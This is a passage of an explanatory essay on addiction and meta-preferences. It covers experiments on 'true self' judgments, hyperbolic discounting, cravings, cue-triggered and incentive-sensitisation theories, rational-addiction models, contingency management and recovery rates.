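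On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. In the story about alcoholism, about 65 per cent of those who read the good version chose the true self, compared with 35 per cent of those who read the bad version. But in a story about a boss, about 59 per cent saw the true self in the change for the worse and 44 per cent in the change for the better. The overall effect was smaller than in 2014, with a partial eta squared (roughly, the share of variation explained by the kind of change) of 0.20 compared with 0.39.

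In the other experiment, participants' judgments varied with their own values. They rated on a nine-point scale how strongly they agreed that someone's true self had emerged when that person changed. Liberals averaged 6.11 for changes in a liberal direction, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and 4.89 for changes in a conservative direction, such as from atheist to religious. Conservatives averaged 5.57 for the liberal changes and 6.63 for the conservative ones. This effect was much larger than in the original.

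These stories were about changes in behaviour, and none described anyone rejecting a desire. The third experiment, which Lee and Feldman left out, came closer to this by using conflicts like Larry's, between attraction to men and a belief that such attraction is wrong. Liberals tended to see the attraction as part of the true self, while conservatives tended to see the belief as part of it. If people simply sided with reflective belief, both groups should have chosen the belief.

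In *'True self' Journal Club*, an online symposium, two commentators suggested explanations for this bias based on reputation and on people's inflated views of their own abilities. The reply was that people show the same bias when they judge others, which self-flattery alone would not explain. Self-flattery may still add to the bias, as the experiment described next suggests.

*Supplemental Online Materials (SOM) for The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports a more direct comparison of reflection with impulse, with about 1,200 participants. They read about decisions in which a person's gut favoured an act and the head opposed it, or the reverse. Some acts were neutral, such as buying a sandwich, and some were bad, such as stealing one. Participants then rated how much the person, who was sometimes the participant, authentically preferred to do the act. The average rating was 3.44 when the gut favoured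 the act and 3.18 when the head did. The difference between neutral acts (3.98) and bad ones (2.63) was about five times as large. Participants were reluctant to say that others authentically preferred bad acts, and even more reluctant to say so of themselves.

The participants also said what had revealed the authentic preference. When the gut favoured a bad act, 51 per cent named the head and 15 per cent the gut. When the head favoured it, 46 per cent named the gut and 15 per cent the head. The most common answer was therefore whichever side opposed the bad act. Yet when researchers asked another 200 people what generally reveals someone's true preference, 56 per cent chose gut instinct, 30 per cent chose careful thought, and only about 12 per cent chose whatever is good or right. People apparently rely on goodness much more than they realise.

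Knobe wanted a morally neutral test, so he imagined Sandra as a student who longs to study one subject but concludes on reflection that she should study another. He reports that most people identify her true self with the longing, but he gives no figures. The comparison of head and gut supports him only weakly, because in its neutral scenarios about 55 per cent of people named the gut and 43 per cent the head, a gap that could be due to chance. These scenarios are also not quite about meta-preferences, since a student may trust her head without wishing her longing away. Still, they are evidence against the idea that people generally identify someone with her reflective side.

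People probably respond to more than how bad a drug is. In an experiment in *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, participants read about Jim, who takes either a good drug or a bad one and becomes either a better or a worse person. They judged him much further from his true self when he became worse, whichever drug he took. If this holds for Sandra, people see her craving as not truly hers because they expect heroin to make her a worse person. Participants also rated how much Jim had changed as a person, and here the researchers had not predicted the result. A good drug that improved him seemed to change him about as much as a drug that made him worse.

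These findings weaken one argument for the authority of meta-preferences. Philosophers have often taken the reaction that an addict's craving is not really his as evidence that his rejection of the craving makes it alien. If people react the same way to bad desires that nobody rejects, but not to good desires that are rejected, the reaction is poor evidence. Related experiments suggest that belief in a good true self also affects whether people think someone has shown weakness of will (akrasia), so those intuitions may have the same flaw.

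The findings can't show that reflective endorsement has no authority. Most people might be wrong about what makes a desire someone's own, and a person may have reason to act on a desire she endorses even if others wouldn't place it in her true self. People also differ, and their average reaction to Sandra can't establish which of them is right. *True to which self?* reports, from nine main studies and two pilots with 3,264 participants in all, that people are more satisfied with having resisted temptation the more they rely on reason over feelings.

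Watson could accept all of these results, since his account depends on what Sandra would defend in a cool moment and not on how she looks to others. But in the reversed case, she might calmly and honestly conclude that fitting in with her friends is worth using heroin. Watson would then have to say that her aversion obstructs her, and that when it keeps her from the drug, she fails to get what she most values.

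## Why does the urge win at the moment of choice?

A smoker may decide at breakfast that she should not smoke but accept a cigarette at a party that evening. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have proposed several mechanisms for this. The cigarette may gain value because it is close, a craving may make it temporarily more valuable to her, or something other than its value may cause her to take it. A stronger wish to quit would help in some of these cases but not in others.

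### Rewards that gain value as they get closer

People usually give a reward less weight the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that the shape of this discounting makes people reverse their preferences. On his account, the present value of a reward is roughly

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is its value when it arrives, D is the delay and k measures how steeply the person discounts. The curve is a hyperbola, so value falls quickly over the first few days of delay and slowly after that.

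Suppose that k is 1 per day and that a woman can have either 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 13.

| When she compares them | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 |
| Day 8 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| Day 9 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/5 = 20 |
| Day 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

She starts out preferring the larger reward, is indifferent on day 8, and by day 10 values the smaller one twice as much as the larger one. She learns nothing new about either reward in that time, but the smaller one's value to her grows elevenfold while the larger one's grows only three and a half times.

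Impatience alone would not produce this reversal. In standard economic models, people discount a reward by a fixed proportion for each day of delay, so their preference doesn't change as the rewards get closer. If the woman takes off 10 per cent a day, the 100 is worth about 1.46 times as much to her as the 50, whether she compares them a month ahead or on day 10. If she takes off 30 per cent a day, she is much more impatient and prefers the 50 throughout.

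If we set the two values equal under hyperbolic discounting, we find that she switches to the smaller reward 3 − 1/k days before it arrives. When k is 1, she switches two days before. If k is below one third, she never switches. She never switches more than three days ahead, however large k is, so even an extremely impatient person would choose the larger reward if asked a week beforehand.

For a smoker, the cigarette is the smaller reward and the benefit of abstaining is the larger, later one. On Monday she prefers not to smoke at Friday's party. If she foresees how she will feel on Friday, she may also hope that she won't prefer smoking then. This meta-preference fails because the cigarette's value grows just when she has to refuse it. (Ainslie also studied personal rules and commitment devices, by which people try to protect Monday's preference.)

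Researchers usually estimate k by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, such as $100. The sums are often hypothetical, but according to *Impulsive delayed reward discounting as a genetically-influenced target for drug abuse prevention*, several studies suggest that people respond similarly when the money is real.

Addicts discount more steeply on average. *The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use* summarises two meta-analyses. In the earlier one, 74 per cent of 27 substance use studies found steeper discounting among people with a substance use disorder than among controls, although the overall effect was small and varied greatly between studies. The later one also found a small effect, and discounting was more strongly related to the severity of people's problems than to how much they used. *The Use of Nonmonetary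 Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* calls the effects in the earlier meta-analysis large for people with a diagnosis. These descriptions are compatible if discounting has more to do with losing control of drug use than with drug use itself.

Whether steep discounting causes addiction is less clear. *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders* reports a 99 per cent probability that people who discounted more steeply at the start met more criteria for a substance use disorder a year later, though the effect was small. The steep discounting came first, but some other trait could have caused both. If discount rates settled before most people first tried drugs, drug use would be less likely to explain them. However, the long-term studies reviewed in *Longitudinal Associations Among Socioeconomic Status, Delay Discounting, and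 Substance Use in Adolescence* disagree on when discounting settles. One found that it falls through adolescence before levelling off, while two others found it stable.

The influence may also run the other way. Lewis (2011) argued that repeated surges of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, increase the appeal of addictive activities, reduce the appeal of others, and damage the abilities a person needs to choose between them. *Impulsivity and cigarette smoking* supports the idea that steep discounting is a fairly stable trait found across many psychological disorders, not only addiction. It may therefore make people vulnerable to addiction without explaining why only some of them become addicted.

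Most of this evidence is about how steeply people discount, and steep discounting need not produce reversals, as shown by the example of the woman who discounts by 30 per cent a day. Estimating k already assumes the curve is a hyperbola. To show that a smoker reverses her preference, researchers would have to ask her about the same cigarette on Monday and again on Friday.

A single discount rate, k, cannot describe everything an addict wants. *Observed and Normative Discount Functions in Addiction and other Diseases* reports that users of cigarettes, heroin, cocaine and alcohol all discounted their own drug more steeply than money. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) argued that a general weakness for immediate pleasures would affect drinking water as much as injecting heroin. Economic theories of addiction therefore add that past use makes further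 use more rewarding. Bernheim and Rangel thought this was hard to reconcile with evidence that the high tends to fade.

Another objection to hyperbolic discounting as an explanation is that some addicts describe taking a drug as a mistake even while they take it. A hyperbolic discounter smokes because she values smoking more at that moment, so she has no reason to think she is making a mistake as she does it.

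### Cravings that change what seems worth having

In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein grouped drug cravings with hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire and strong emotions as "visceral factors". Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how desirable other things are. A craving can therefore raise the value of a cigarette that has been within reach all day. Visceral factors also come and go with circumstances much faster than tastes do.

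Loewenstein thought that whether a person would be better off with different preferences was an abstract philosophical question, but that she would obviously be better off without hunger if she ate the same either way. Some smokers may likewise object to a craving only because it is unpleasant.

Mild visceral factors do little harm. Someone who is slightly sleepy, for example, can sensibly decide to leave work early. As these factors intensify, they narrow attention, and other goods lose value compared with the one that would bring relief. Cocaine users report that during a binge they think of almost nothing but the drug, and that food, sleep, money, family and even survival stop mattering. Loewenstein argued that intense cravings also focus people on the present and make them more selfish.

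In the strength condition, a craving may therefore lower G, the gain to a smoker's other ends, as well as raise S. If her health and football seem less important during a craving, so that G falls from 4 to 1, she compares 4 with 12 instead of 7 with 12, as in the earlier example. Her meta-preference fails because she really does value the cigarette more while the craving lasts.

Loewenstein's account differs from hyperbolic discounting in a way researchers can test. He expected a hungry person to be short-sighted about food but probably no more short-sighted than usual about money, as long as she couldn't buy food with it. Something similar seems to happen with drugs. In an experiment with people taking maintenance medication for opioid addiction, participants would pay more for foods and other items connected with their drug use when they craved opioids more, but not for other items they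 found equally desirable.

Loewenstein's other main claim was that people in a cool state underestimate how much a craving will affect them. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Badger and colleagues (2007) with people taking buprenorphine, a prescribed heroin substitute. Participants chose between cash and an extra dose, to take immediately or receive later. When they were craving, they valued an immediate dose at a median of $75. They valued a later dose less if they were not craving when they chose, although they would presumably need it just as much then. The researchers concluded that addicts "under-appreciate the effects of deprivation when they are not actually deprived". Some of the difference may also arise because people who are craving overestimate how much they will want the drug later.

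A meta-preference that looks strong enough can still fail if the person underestimates a craving. A smoker who wants the pill at breakfast may book an evening appointment to get it, expecting to want it just as much then, and go home without it. If she had predicted her craving, she might have insisted on a morning appointment.

Loewenstein has to explain what is wrong with acting on a craving. It is sensible to eat when hungry, and if a cigarette really is worth more to someone who craves it, she may be right to smoke it. He replied that the most intense visceral factors lead people to do things they know are against their interests. His example is Charlie T, a former heroin user who, after a long time off the drug, suddenly rushed out of his house to find some. The pharmacologist Avram Goldstein, who told the story, said Charlie knew at the time that this was disastrous for him.

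Charlie's case supports the claim that something had gone wrong, but it fits badly with the idea that craving had raised the value of heroin to him. If craving had done that, he should have thought the heroin was worth the disaster. Loewenstein retold a stranger case, in which a brain-surgery patient said she wasn't hungry and didn't want a steak. Minutes later she pushed other patients aside at lunch and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. Loewenstein thought that visceral factors could sometimes drive behaviour directly, without any judgement about what is worth having, but he left open how much behaviour they control this way.

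### Cues that trigger use whatever the person prefers

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, built a model of addiction on the assumptions that addicts often take drugs by mistake, that past use makes them more sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they understand this and try to manage it. A cue might be the smell of smoke, a bar where the person used to drink, or a friend who still uses.

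In the model, a person is always in either a cold or a hot mode. In the cold mode, she considers all her options, including how they will affect her later behaviour, and chooses the one she most prefers. In the hot mode, she takes the drug regardless of what she prefers. She may have a craving in the cold mode and successfully resist it, so this mode is not quite the same as a cool state. Whether she enters the hot mode depends on how much she has used the drug before, how she lives (she will meet more cues at a bar than at home), and luck.

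Suppose a smoker has a 5 per cent chance of entering the hot mode in any week, and that she always smokes in that mode and never otherwise. Her chance of getting through a year without smoking is 0.95^52, or about 7 per cent. Doubling the strength of her wish to quit would change this only if it led her to avoid some of the cues, because in the hot mode she isn't weighing that wish against anything. If a slip makes her more sensitive to cues, her chance of abstaining in later weeks falls.

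*From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) explains the hot mode by how the brain learns to predict rewards. In experiments, often with monkeys, researchers gave animals a cue and then a reward a few seconds later. At first the animals' dopamine system fired when the reward came. After repeated trials it fired at the cue instead, and more strongly if the usual reward was larger. When researchers increased the reward, it fired at both the cue and the reward until the animals learned to expect the larger amount.

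The brain's dopamine system roughly forecasts how pleasant an ordinary reward will be. Addictive drugs act on this system directly, so it comes to forecast more pleasure than they give. A person can sometimes override the forecast by thinking about the consequences, but she can't correct it just by knowing that it is wrong. Bernheim and Rangel argued that she has one set of preferences and a faulty system for forecasting what will satisfy them, rather than two selves with different preferences.

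Their 2002 version put more weight on attention. It proposed that cues focus a person's mind on the drug and the high, so she may not consider the alternatives or the consequences at all. That would explain why reminding a recovering addict of a harm she already knows about can help her through a craving. But Charlie T had the consequences in mind, so the distorted forecast is probably the better explanation for him.

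Some evidence suggests that cues matter in the way the model requires. American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less than other young male addicts of the period. Bernheim and Rangel suggested that this was because the veterans met fewer familiar cues at home. They also noted that more educated smokers are not much more likely to want to quit or to try, but are far more likely to succeed. This suggests that success depends on something besides the wish to stop, perhaps the ability to override an impulse or having fewer friends who smoke.

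A problem for the model is that we can't tell from a smoker's choices alone whether she smoked in the hot mode because of a cue or in the cold mode because she preferred to, so we can't tell which cigarettes were mistakes. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* proposes a later model in which cues cause sudden preference reversals, and derives tests for it that combine choices with other kinds of data. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's model, it uses two selves.

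The sharp division between modes may also be too simple. Addicts often respond to prices and threats, so their preferences must influence at least some of their drug use. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy went further and modelled addiction as fully rational. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* argues that errors at several points in the decision system may keep people using drugs, and that an imbalance between a hot and a cold system is only one of them.

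*Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* describes two errors that can let an urge win. A person may deliberate using information that a cue has distorted, or she may fail to deliberate or to act on the result. A smoker who makes the first error will think at the time that the cigarette is worth it. Only in the second error is the person's motive detached from her judgment of what is worth doing.

### Wanting without liking

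For much of the twentieth century, most researchers thought that people first take drugs for pleasure and later to escape withdrawal. That view does not explain why many people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their alternative theory, in which addiction makes a person want a drug more without making her like it more.

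The theory came out of an experiment that contradicted what many neuroscientists thought in the 1980s, that dopamine produced pleasure. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so Berridge and his colleagues could measure how much rats liked a taste. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as usual. They could also learn to dislike the taste after it was paired with illness. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without liking it more.

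Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine gives rewards and their cues "incentive salience", which draws an animal's attention to them and makes the animal seek them. They call this "wanting". *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that the term is in quotation marks because, unlike ordinary wanting, it need not involve a conscious goal.

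Taking drugs repeatedly, especially in binges, makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to drugs and drug cues, and this sensitisation can last for years. A vulnerable person therefore comes to "want" the drug more and more, whether or not she likes it more. Her "wanting" comes in bursts when she encounters a cue or vividly imagines taking the drug, and it is stronger under stress. Not everyone is vulnerable, and only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted.

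Craving also depends on context. Flight attendants who smoke usually have no craving for most of a long flight and begin to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. Hyperbolic discounting would also predict that the cigarette's value rises as landing gets closer. Lewis linked craving to discounting, arguing that dopamine-based craving peaks when a drug becomes available and makes the drug more attractive too quickly for rational judgement to keep up.

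Several findings in people fit the idea that wanting and liking are separate. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want rewards, but not how much they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do. Yet up to 45 per cent of patients on some dopamine-stimulating medicines develop strong new urges, in some cases to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

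In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for an infusion of salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel or to measurably affect the heart. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar experiment, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they said was a placebo, though they would not work for a real placebo.

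### Does the stronger motive reflect the greater value?

Incentive salience gives a reason to doubt the assumption behind revealed preference, that when a person wants two things, she chooses the one she values more. *Are wireheads happy?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, applies this doubt to an argument by the economist Steven Landsburg. Landsburg concluded from a poll that two thirds of New Yorkers lie when they say they would rather live elsewhere, since they could move and don't. Alexander replied that people may be truthful about what they enjoy but lack the motivation to pursue it. He loved every minute of writing a novel but never got past the second chapter, because he could not make himself sit down and start.

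This could defeat a meta-preference that meets the strength condition. In the cool state, the smoker values the pill at 7 − 2 = 5 after its cost and smoking at 4, so she should take the pill. If the packet on the table adds 3 to her motive to keep smoking but nothing to the value she sees in it, she acts as if smoking were worth 7 and doesn't take the pill, even though she correctly judges that she would be better off taking it. If a pull of this kind simply adds to her other motives, M would have to rise from 7 to more than 9 to overcome it. An observer who inferred her values from her choice would wrongly conclude that she values smoking more than taking the pill.

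But liking also differs from valuing. People value things they don't enjoy, such as life insurance, and a commenter on Alexander's essay said she would rather have what she wanted than what would make her happy. Another commenter objected that Alexander had used "utility" to mean both what people choose and what makes their lives go well, and Alexander accepted the criticism. So people may "want" something more than they like it and still judge it worth having. The drinkers in the ten-year study may have come to value alcohol more, for reasons other than pleasure.

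The cocaine experiment is better evidence on this point, because the participants judged the drug button worthless and still favoured it. However, they had little reason to prefer the other button, which gave them only salt water. The experiment therefore shows that people can be drawn to something they see no value in, but not that this pull can overcome a strong judgement against it, as it would have to in the unwilling addict.

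An experiment on rats comes closer to such a conflict. Researchers stimulated part of each rat's brain whenever it met a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Normally a rat avoids the rod after one or two shocks. These rats kept coming back to touch it, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although nothing suggested that the shocks had become pleasant. When researchers paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, rats pursued the paired reward and ignored the other. Robinson and Berridge think people may "want" something they do not like at all only in a few extreme cases of addiction. The experiment also does not show "wanting" overriding a considered view, because a rat has no such view of shock rods.

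Some habit theories explain much of the same behaviour differently, saying that addicts repeat an action without any strong motive for it. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He was in the habit of smoking after food, and had lit up because he wasn't paying attention. Robinson and Berridge reply that habit can't be the main problem in addiction, since addicts have to find money, dealers and drugs in new ways every day. That seems right about heroin but is less convincing about cigarettes, which take no ingenuity to light.

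Some researchers argue that addiction comes from too little dopamine, which would leave people less able to enjoy anything. They cite brain scans showing that addicts have fewer dopamine receptors. Robinson and Berridge answer that heavy drug use may cause this loss of receptors, that not every study finds it, and that drug cues still set off strong reactions in many of the same people.

A simpler theory is that addiction depends on how much someone values a drug compared with other rewards. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards* contrasts this view with theories in which cues, habits or compulsion take over from ordinary valuation. If relative value is enough to explain addiction, the smoker's meta-preference fails because she has too few other rewards she values, and a better job or new friends might help her more than avoiding cues. The button experiments are hard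 to explain this way, but most addicts take doses they can feel.

The incentive-sensitisation theory remains a leading account, though its scope is still disputed. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, published in January 2026, restates the theory's main claims and addresses the objection by some researchers that heroin and similar drugs don't depend on dopamine as cocaine does. In their earlier review, Robinson and Berridge had answered that opioids release dopamine indirectly, by suppressing cells that normally hold it back, and that heroin cues trigger the same brain reactions in users as cues for other drugs. They conceded that opioids may differ in how much dopamine they release. If the critics are right, the theory may explain Charlie T's rush for heroin less well than a smoker's trouble with cigarettes.

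Robinson and Berridge do not claim that "wanting" is irresistible. Most addicts can refuse a drug at times, and can put off taking it if the penalty is high enough. But they think a sensitised person feels unusually intense temptation whenever she meets a cue, and that few people could resist it every time. Someone who gets 20 chances to smoke each day and refuses 99 in 100 will still smoke about once every five days.

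## Do some addicts' meta-preferences never win?

If few people can resist every temptation, some addicts may spend their whole lives wanting to be rid of a craving and never manage it. There are two reasons to doubt this, one conceptual and one empirical. A wish that never changes what a person does may not count as a preference. And since most addicts eventually stop, lifelong failure may be very rare.

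### Does a smoker who never quits really want to?

Economists have made the most thorough case that addicts do what they prefer. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, modelled an addict as someone who plans her consumption over her whole life and keeps to the plan. Her satisfaction at any moment depends on how much of the drug she takes, what else she consumes, and a stock of past use. If K is that stock, a the amount she takes and δ the rate at which the stock wears off, then

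change in K = a − δK.

Past use makes an addict's life worse but makes another dose worth more to her. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for a person if taking more of it now leads her to take more later.

Suppose half the stock, K, wears off each year, and a smoker's best plan is to smoke enough to add K − 5 a year, or nothing if K is below 5. A stock of 10 then stays at 10, because she adds 5 and loses 5. If she starts at 11, she has 11.5 after a year and 12.25 after two, and she smokes more each year. If she starts at 9, she falls to 8.5, then 7.75, and eventually stops. A divorce or a change in price can therefore determine whether someone smokes for life, even if her underlying tastes stay the same. In the model, a person who quits a strong enough addiction does so all at once.

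Becker and Murphy compared addicts who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both will make the change when they find a method whose long-term benefits justify the short-term hardship. Until then, c in the strength condition is too high. A smoker who tries a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging is searching for a method with a lower c, and a rational person who doesn't know which method suits her should expect failures. She can also be rational and unhappy. Many people become addicted after a bereavement or a divorce, and Becker and Murphy thought they would be even unhappier without the drug.

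On this view, the smoker's meta-preference may be real, but nothing has gone wrong when it loses. The view also predicts that addicts look ahead. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, estimated that more addicted smokers respond more to price in the long run than less addicted smokers do. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* describes earlier support for the view as fragile and offers a cleaner test. After an American state passes a cigarette tax rise but before it takes effect, only smokers who think about the future have a reason to cut down, and smoking does fall. But a smoker who wishes she had no craving can look ahead just as well as one who is content. If she expects to smoke less next year because of the tax, keeping up the habit is worth less to her now.

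Economists explain choices by a person's preferences and abilities. In *The Economics of Szasz*, Caplan (2006) treated flu as a limit on ability, but alcoholism as an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods. He proposed the "Gun-to-the-Head Test" for doubtful cases. Under this test, an alcoholic who stops drinking when someone points a gun at him was able to stop all along and preferred not to, whereas no threat will make a paralysed man walk. In a post for Econlib (2018), Caplan guessed that perhaps 95 per cent of alcoholics simply prefer to drink.

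Caplan argues that so many of them say otherwise because expressing regret deflects social and legal penalties. For example, a smoker might get sympathy instead of a lecture by saying she can't stop rather than that she enjoys smoking. *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* recounts some evidence for this cited by critics of the disease view of addiction. Drug users describe their loss of control differently depending on who interviews them. How much alcoholics drink also seems to depend on how much alcohol they believe is in the glass, regardless of how much there is.

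### What can a threat prove?

Caplan's test has trouble with ordinary illness, since many people with flu would get out of bed at gunpoint. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), by Scott Alexander, describes two people, Alice and Bob, who both call in sick, fail to concentrate and lie in bed all day. Alexander complained that although the two behave the same way, Caplan attributes Alice's trouble to her preferences and Bob's to a constraint because of what he assumes about the causes. Caplan had already granted, in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, that physical illness often changes what he wants and also reduces the weight he can lift, which he had checked. If an illness can affect both preferences and constraints, perhaps an addiction can too, and the test does not rule that out.

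The test is even less informative about meta-preferences. A reader of Bet On It, Caplan's blog, suggested that a smoker at gunpoint would have no trouble acting on her meta-preference, because relieving a craving isn't worth dying for. Her behaviour would match her meta-preference, but she would be acting to stay alive. Frankfurt's wanton addict, who doesn't care which desire moves him, and his willing addict, who loves his craving, would both put out the cigarette just as fast. We can't use the test to find out whether M is real, because the behaviour would be the same whether M was 3 or 0.

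How addicts behave when no one is threatening them is a better test of whether they are making excuses. Many try to stop. *A rationale and model for addressing tobacco dependence in substance abuse treatment*, a 2006 review, cites two regional surveys of US patients taking methadone for heroin addiction. Between 70 and 80 per cent were somewhat or very interested in giving up smoking, and between 68 and 75 per cent had tried at least once, but only 11 or 12 per cent were former smokers.

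These attempts suggest that a meta-preference can affect what someone does for years and still fail to change whether she smokes. A sceptic who says the wish never shows in her conduct is overlooking the attempts.

He could reply that the attempts are part of the excuse. *Addiction and Moralization* points out that whether people hold an addict responsible often depends on whether she has sought help and tried to quit. Someone who intends to go on using might therefore still have a reason to join a programme. This explanation works less well for a smoker who throws away her cigarettes on a Sunday night, tells nobody and buys more on Tuesday. It also doesn't explain why she would be frustrated with herself.

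Becker and Murphy can explain a smoker's private attempt to quit as one more experiment with a method, but they would find it harder to explain why anyone pays for a restriction. Suppose a smoker values tonight's cigarette at 4 and an evening without it at 3, and pays 1 to have the local shop refuse to serve her. If nothing else matters to her, she has paid 1 to get 3 instead of 4. If she would have abstained anyway, she has paid 1 for nothing. The payment makes sense if she expects to choose tonight what she now thinks is worse, or if she finds it unpleasant to be tempted. Some smokers do accept terms like these, for example by handing over a deposit that they lose if they smoke. Becker and Murphy noted that in rival models two personalities fight for control, and the one that wants to quit makes commitments to restrict the other. In their own model a person follows a single consistent plan,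 so there is no second personality to restrict.

### Would she be grateful to someone who stopped her?

Another proposed test is to ask how an addict would feel if someone forcibly kept her from the drug. Imagine that guards prevent a heavy smoker from smoking for a year, and a keen jogger from jogging. The smoker has some miserable weeks, but by the end she has mostly lost the urge. She thanks the guards and doesn't start again, even in private. The jogger resents the whole year and goes for a run as soon as they let him out. Before that year, she smoked and he jogged every day, so revealed preference implies that both were doing what they wanted. But the smoker seems to have had a conflict that the jogger didn't.

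Gratitude alone is weak evidence, because the year may have changed what she wants. If the guards had conditioned the jogger to love television, he might have thanked them too, although he never wished to stop jogging. A willing addict who never had a meta-preference against the drug might likewise lose his craving, see his old life as a waste and be grateful. To rule this out, we would have to ask people beforehand, while they were in a cool state, whether they would welcome the year. Those who said yes and were later grateful would have given the same answer with and without the craving.

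The test can also miss real cases. A smoker who relapses on the day of her release may have wanted all along to be rid of the craving, which simply outlasted the guards. Gratitude and a weaker urge are therefore separate results, and only the first bears on whether her meta-preference was real. (It would also be a mistake to define addiction as whatever passes the test, since we could then no longer use the test to find out whether addicts differ from joggers.)

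Some evidence suggests that addicts are grateful for milder interference. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found in American and Canadian surveys that higher cigarette taxes made people who were likely to smoke report being happier. Under Becker and Murphy's model, the taxes should have made smokers less happy, because they only raise the price of something smokers like. But the surveys did not record whether these people wanted to quit, so the result is evidence that some of them have conflicting preferences but does not show which ones.

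### Addicts who stop for money

Much of the evidence that addicts can control their drug use comes from contingency management, a treatment in which patients earn rewards for negative drug tests. In a trial that Stephen Higgins and colleagues published in 1994, 40 people dependent on cocaine received the same counselling, but half, chosen at random, could also earn vouchers for clean urine samples. In the voucher group, 75 per cent completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The voucher group's longest unbroken periods without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6 weeks for the others.

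Nancy Petry and colleagues later tested a cheaper version, with prize draws, on 415 users of cocaine and other stimulants at eight clinics. About 19 per cent of those who could win prizes stayed abstinent for all twelve weeks, compared with 5 per cent of those who couldn't. So a modest reward nearly quadrupled the share who abstained throughout, though about four fifths of those offered it still didn't.

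The neuroscientist Carl Hart gave drug users a more direct choice. He recruited crack users who were not looking for treatment and had them live on a hospital ward. Each day they smoked a sample dose, then chose several times between another dose of the same size and $5, paid when they left. They usually took the drug when the dose was large, but often took the money when the dose was small. Hart reported that when he raised the sum to $20, every participant chose the money, and that methamphetamine users did the same.

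These choices are hard to reconcile with the idea that an addict who has just had some of a drug can't refuse more, but they are weaker evidence about meta-preferences. Hart's participants were not trying to quit, so a man who took the $20 may have been happy with his craving and wanted the money more. They also made their choices on a ward, without the friends, streets and bad days that surround most drug use. The patients in the voucher trials had at least come for treatment. But when a patient stays off the drug for a week while vouchers are on offer, we can't tell how much her meta-preference contributed.

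The largest natural experiment is the return of addicted American soldiers from Vietnam. Bernheim and Rangel noted that these soldiers relapsed much less than other addicts. The sociologist Lee Robins interviewed about 900 enlisted men who had come home in September 1971. About one in five had been addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam. Of these, about 5 per cent became addicted again in their first year home, and 12 per cent at some time in the first three years, although about half used the drug again at least once.

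By then the army was testing soldiers' urine before departure and keeping those who tested positive until they were clean. Many of Robins's men had therefore been through something like the guards' treatment of the smoker, though for much less time. The change of surroundings may have mattered more than the enforced abstinence. Becker and Murphy cited the same research to support their model, arguing that the stress of war can raise a person's demand for a drug and leave him addicted after the stress ends. They also pointed out that many veterans did not stop and that others became dependent on alcohol.

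### How many people never quit?

Surveys of the general population give the most encouraging picture. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, used a survey that asked more than 42,000 Americans about past and present drug problems. Interviewers counted someone as recovered if he had once met the criteria for dependence but had not met them for at least a year. Heyman found that roughly the same proportion of the remaining addicts recovered each year, however long they had been addicted. The third column below gives that yearly chance, calculated from the time it took half of them to recover.

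| Drug | Time for half to recover | Implied chance each year | Still addicted late in life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 years | 16 per cent | About 5 per cent, well into their 40s |
| Cannabis | 6 years | 11 per cent | About 8 per cent, well into their 50s |
| Alcohol | 16 years | 4 per cent | More than 15 per cent, well into their 60s |

We can't infer that addicts were unable to stop from the fact that they never did. Suppose every alcoholic has a 4 per cent chance of recovering each year. Among those who die 20 years after becoming dependent, about 44 per cent will never have recovered, even though they had the same chance each year as those who did.

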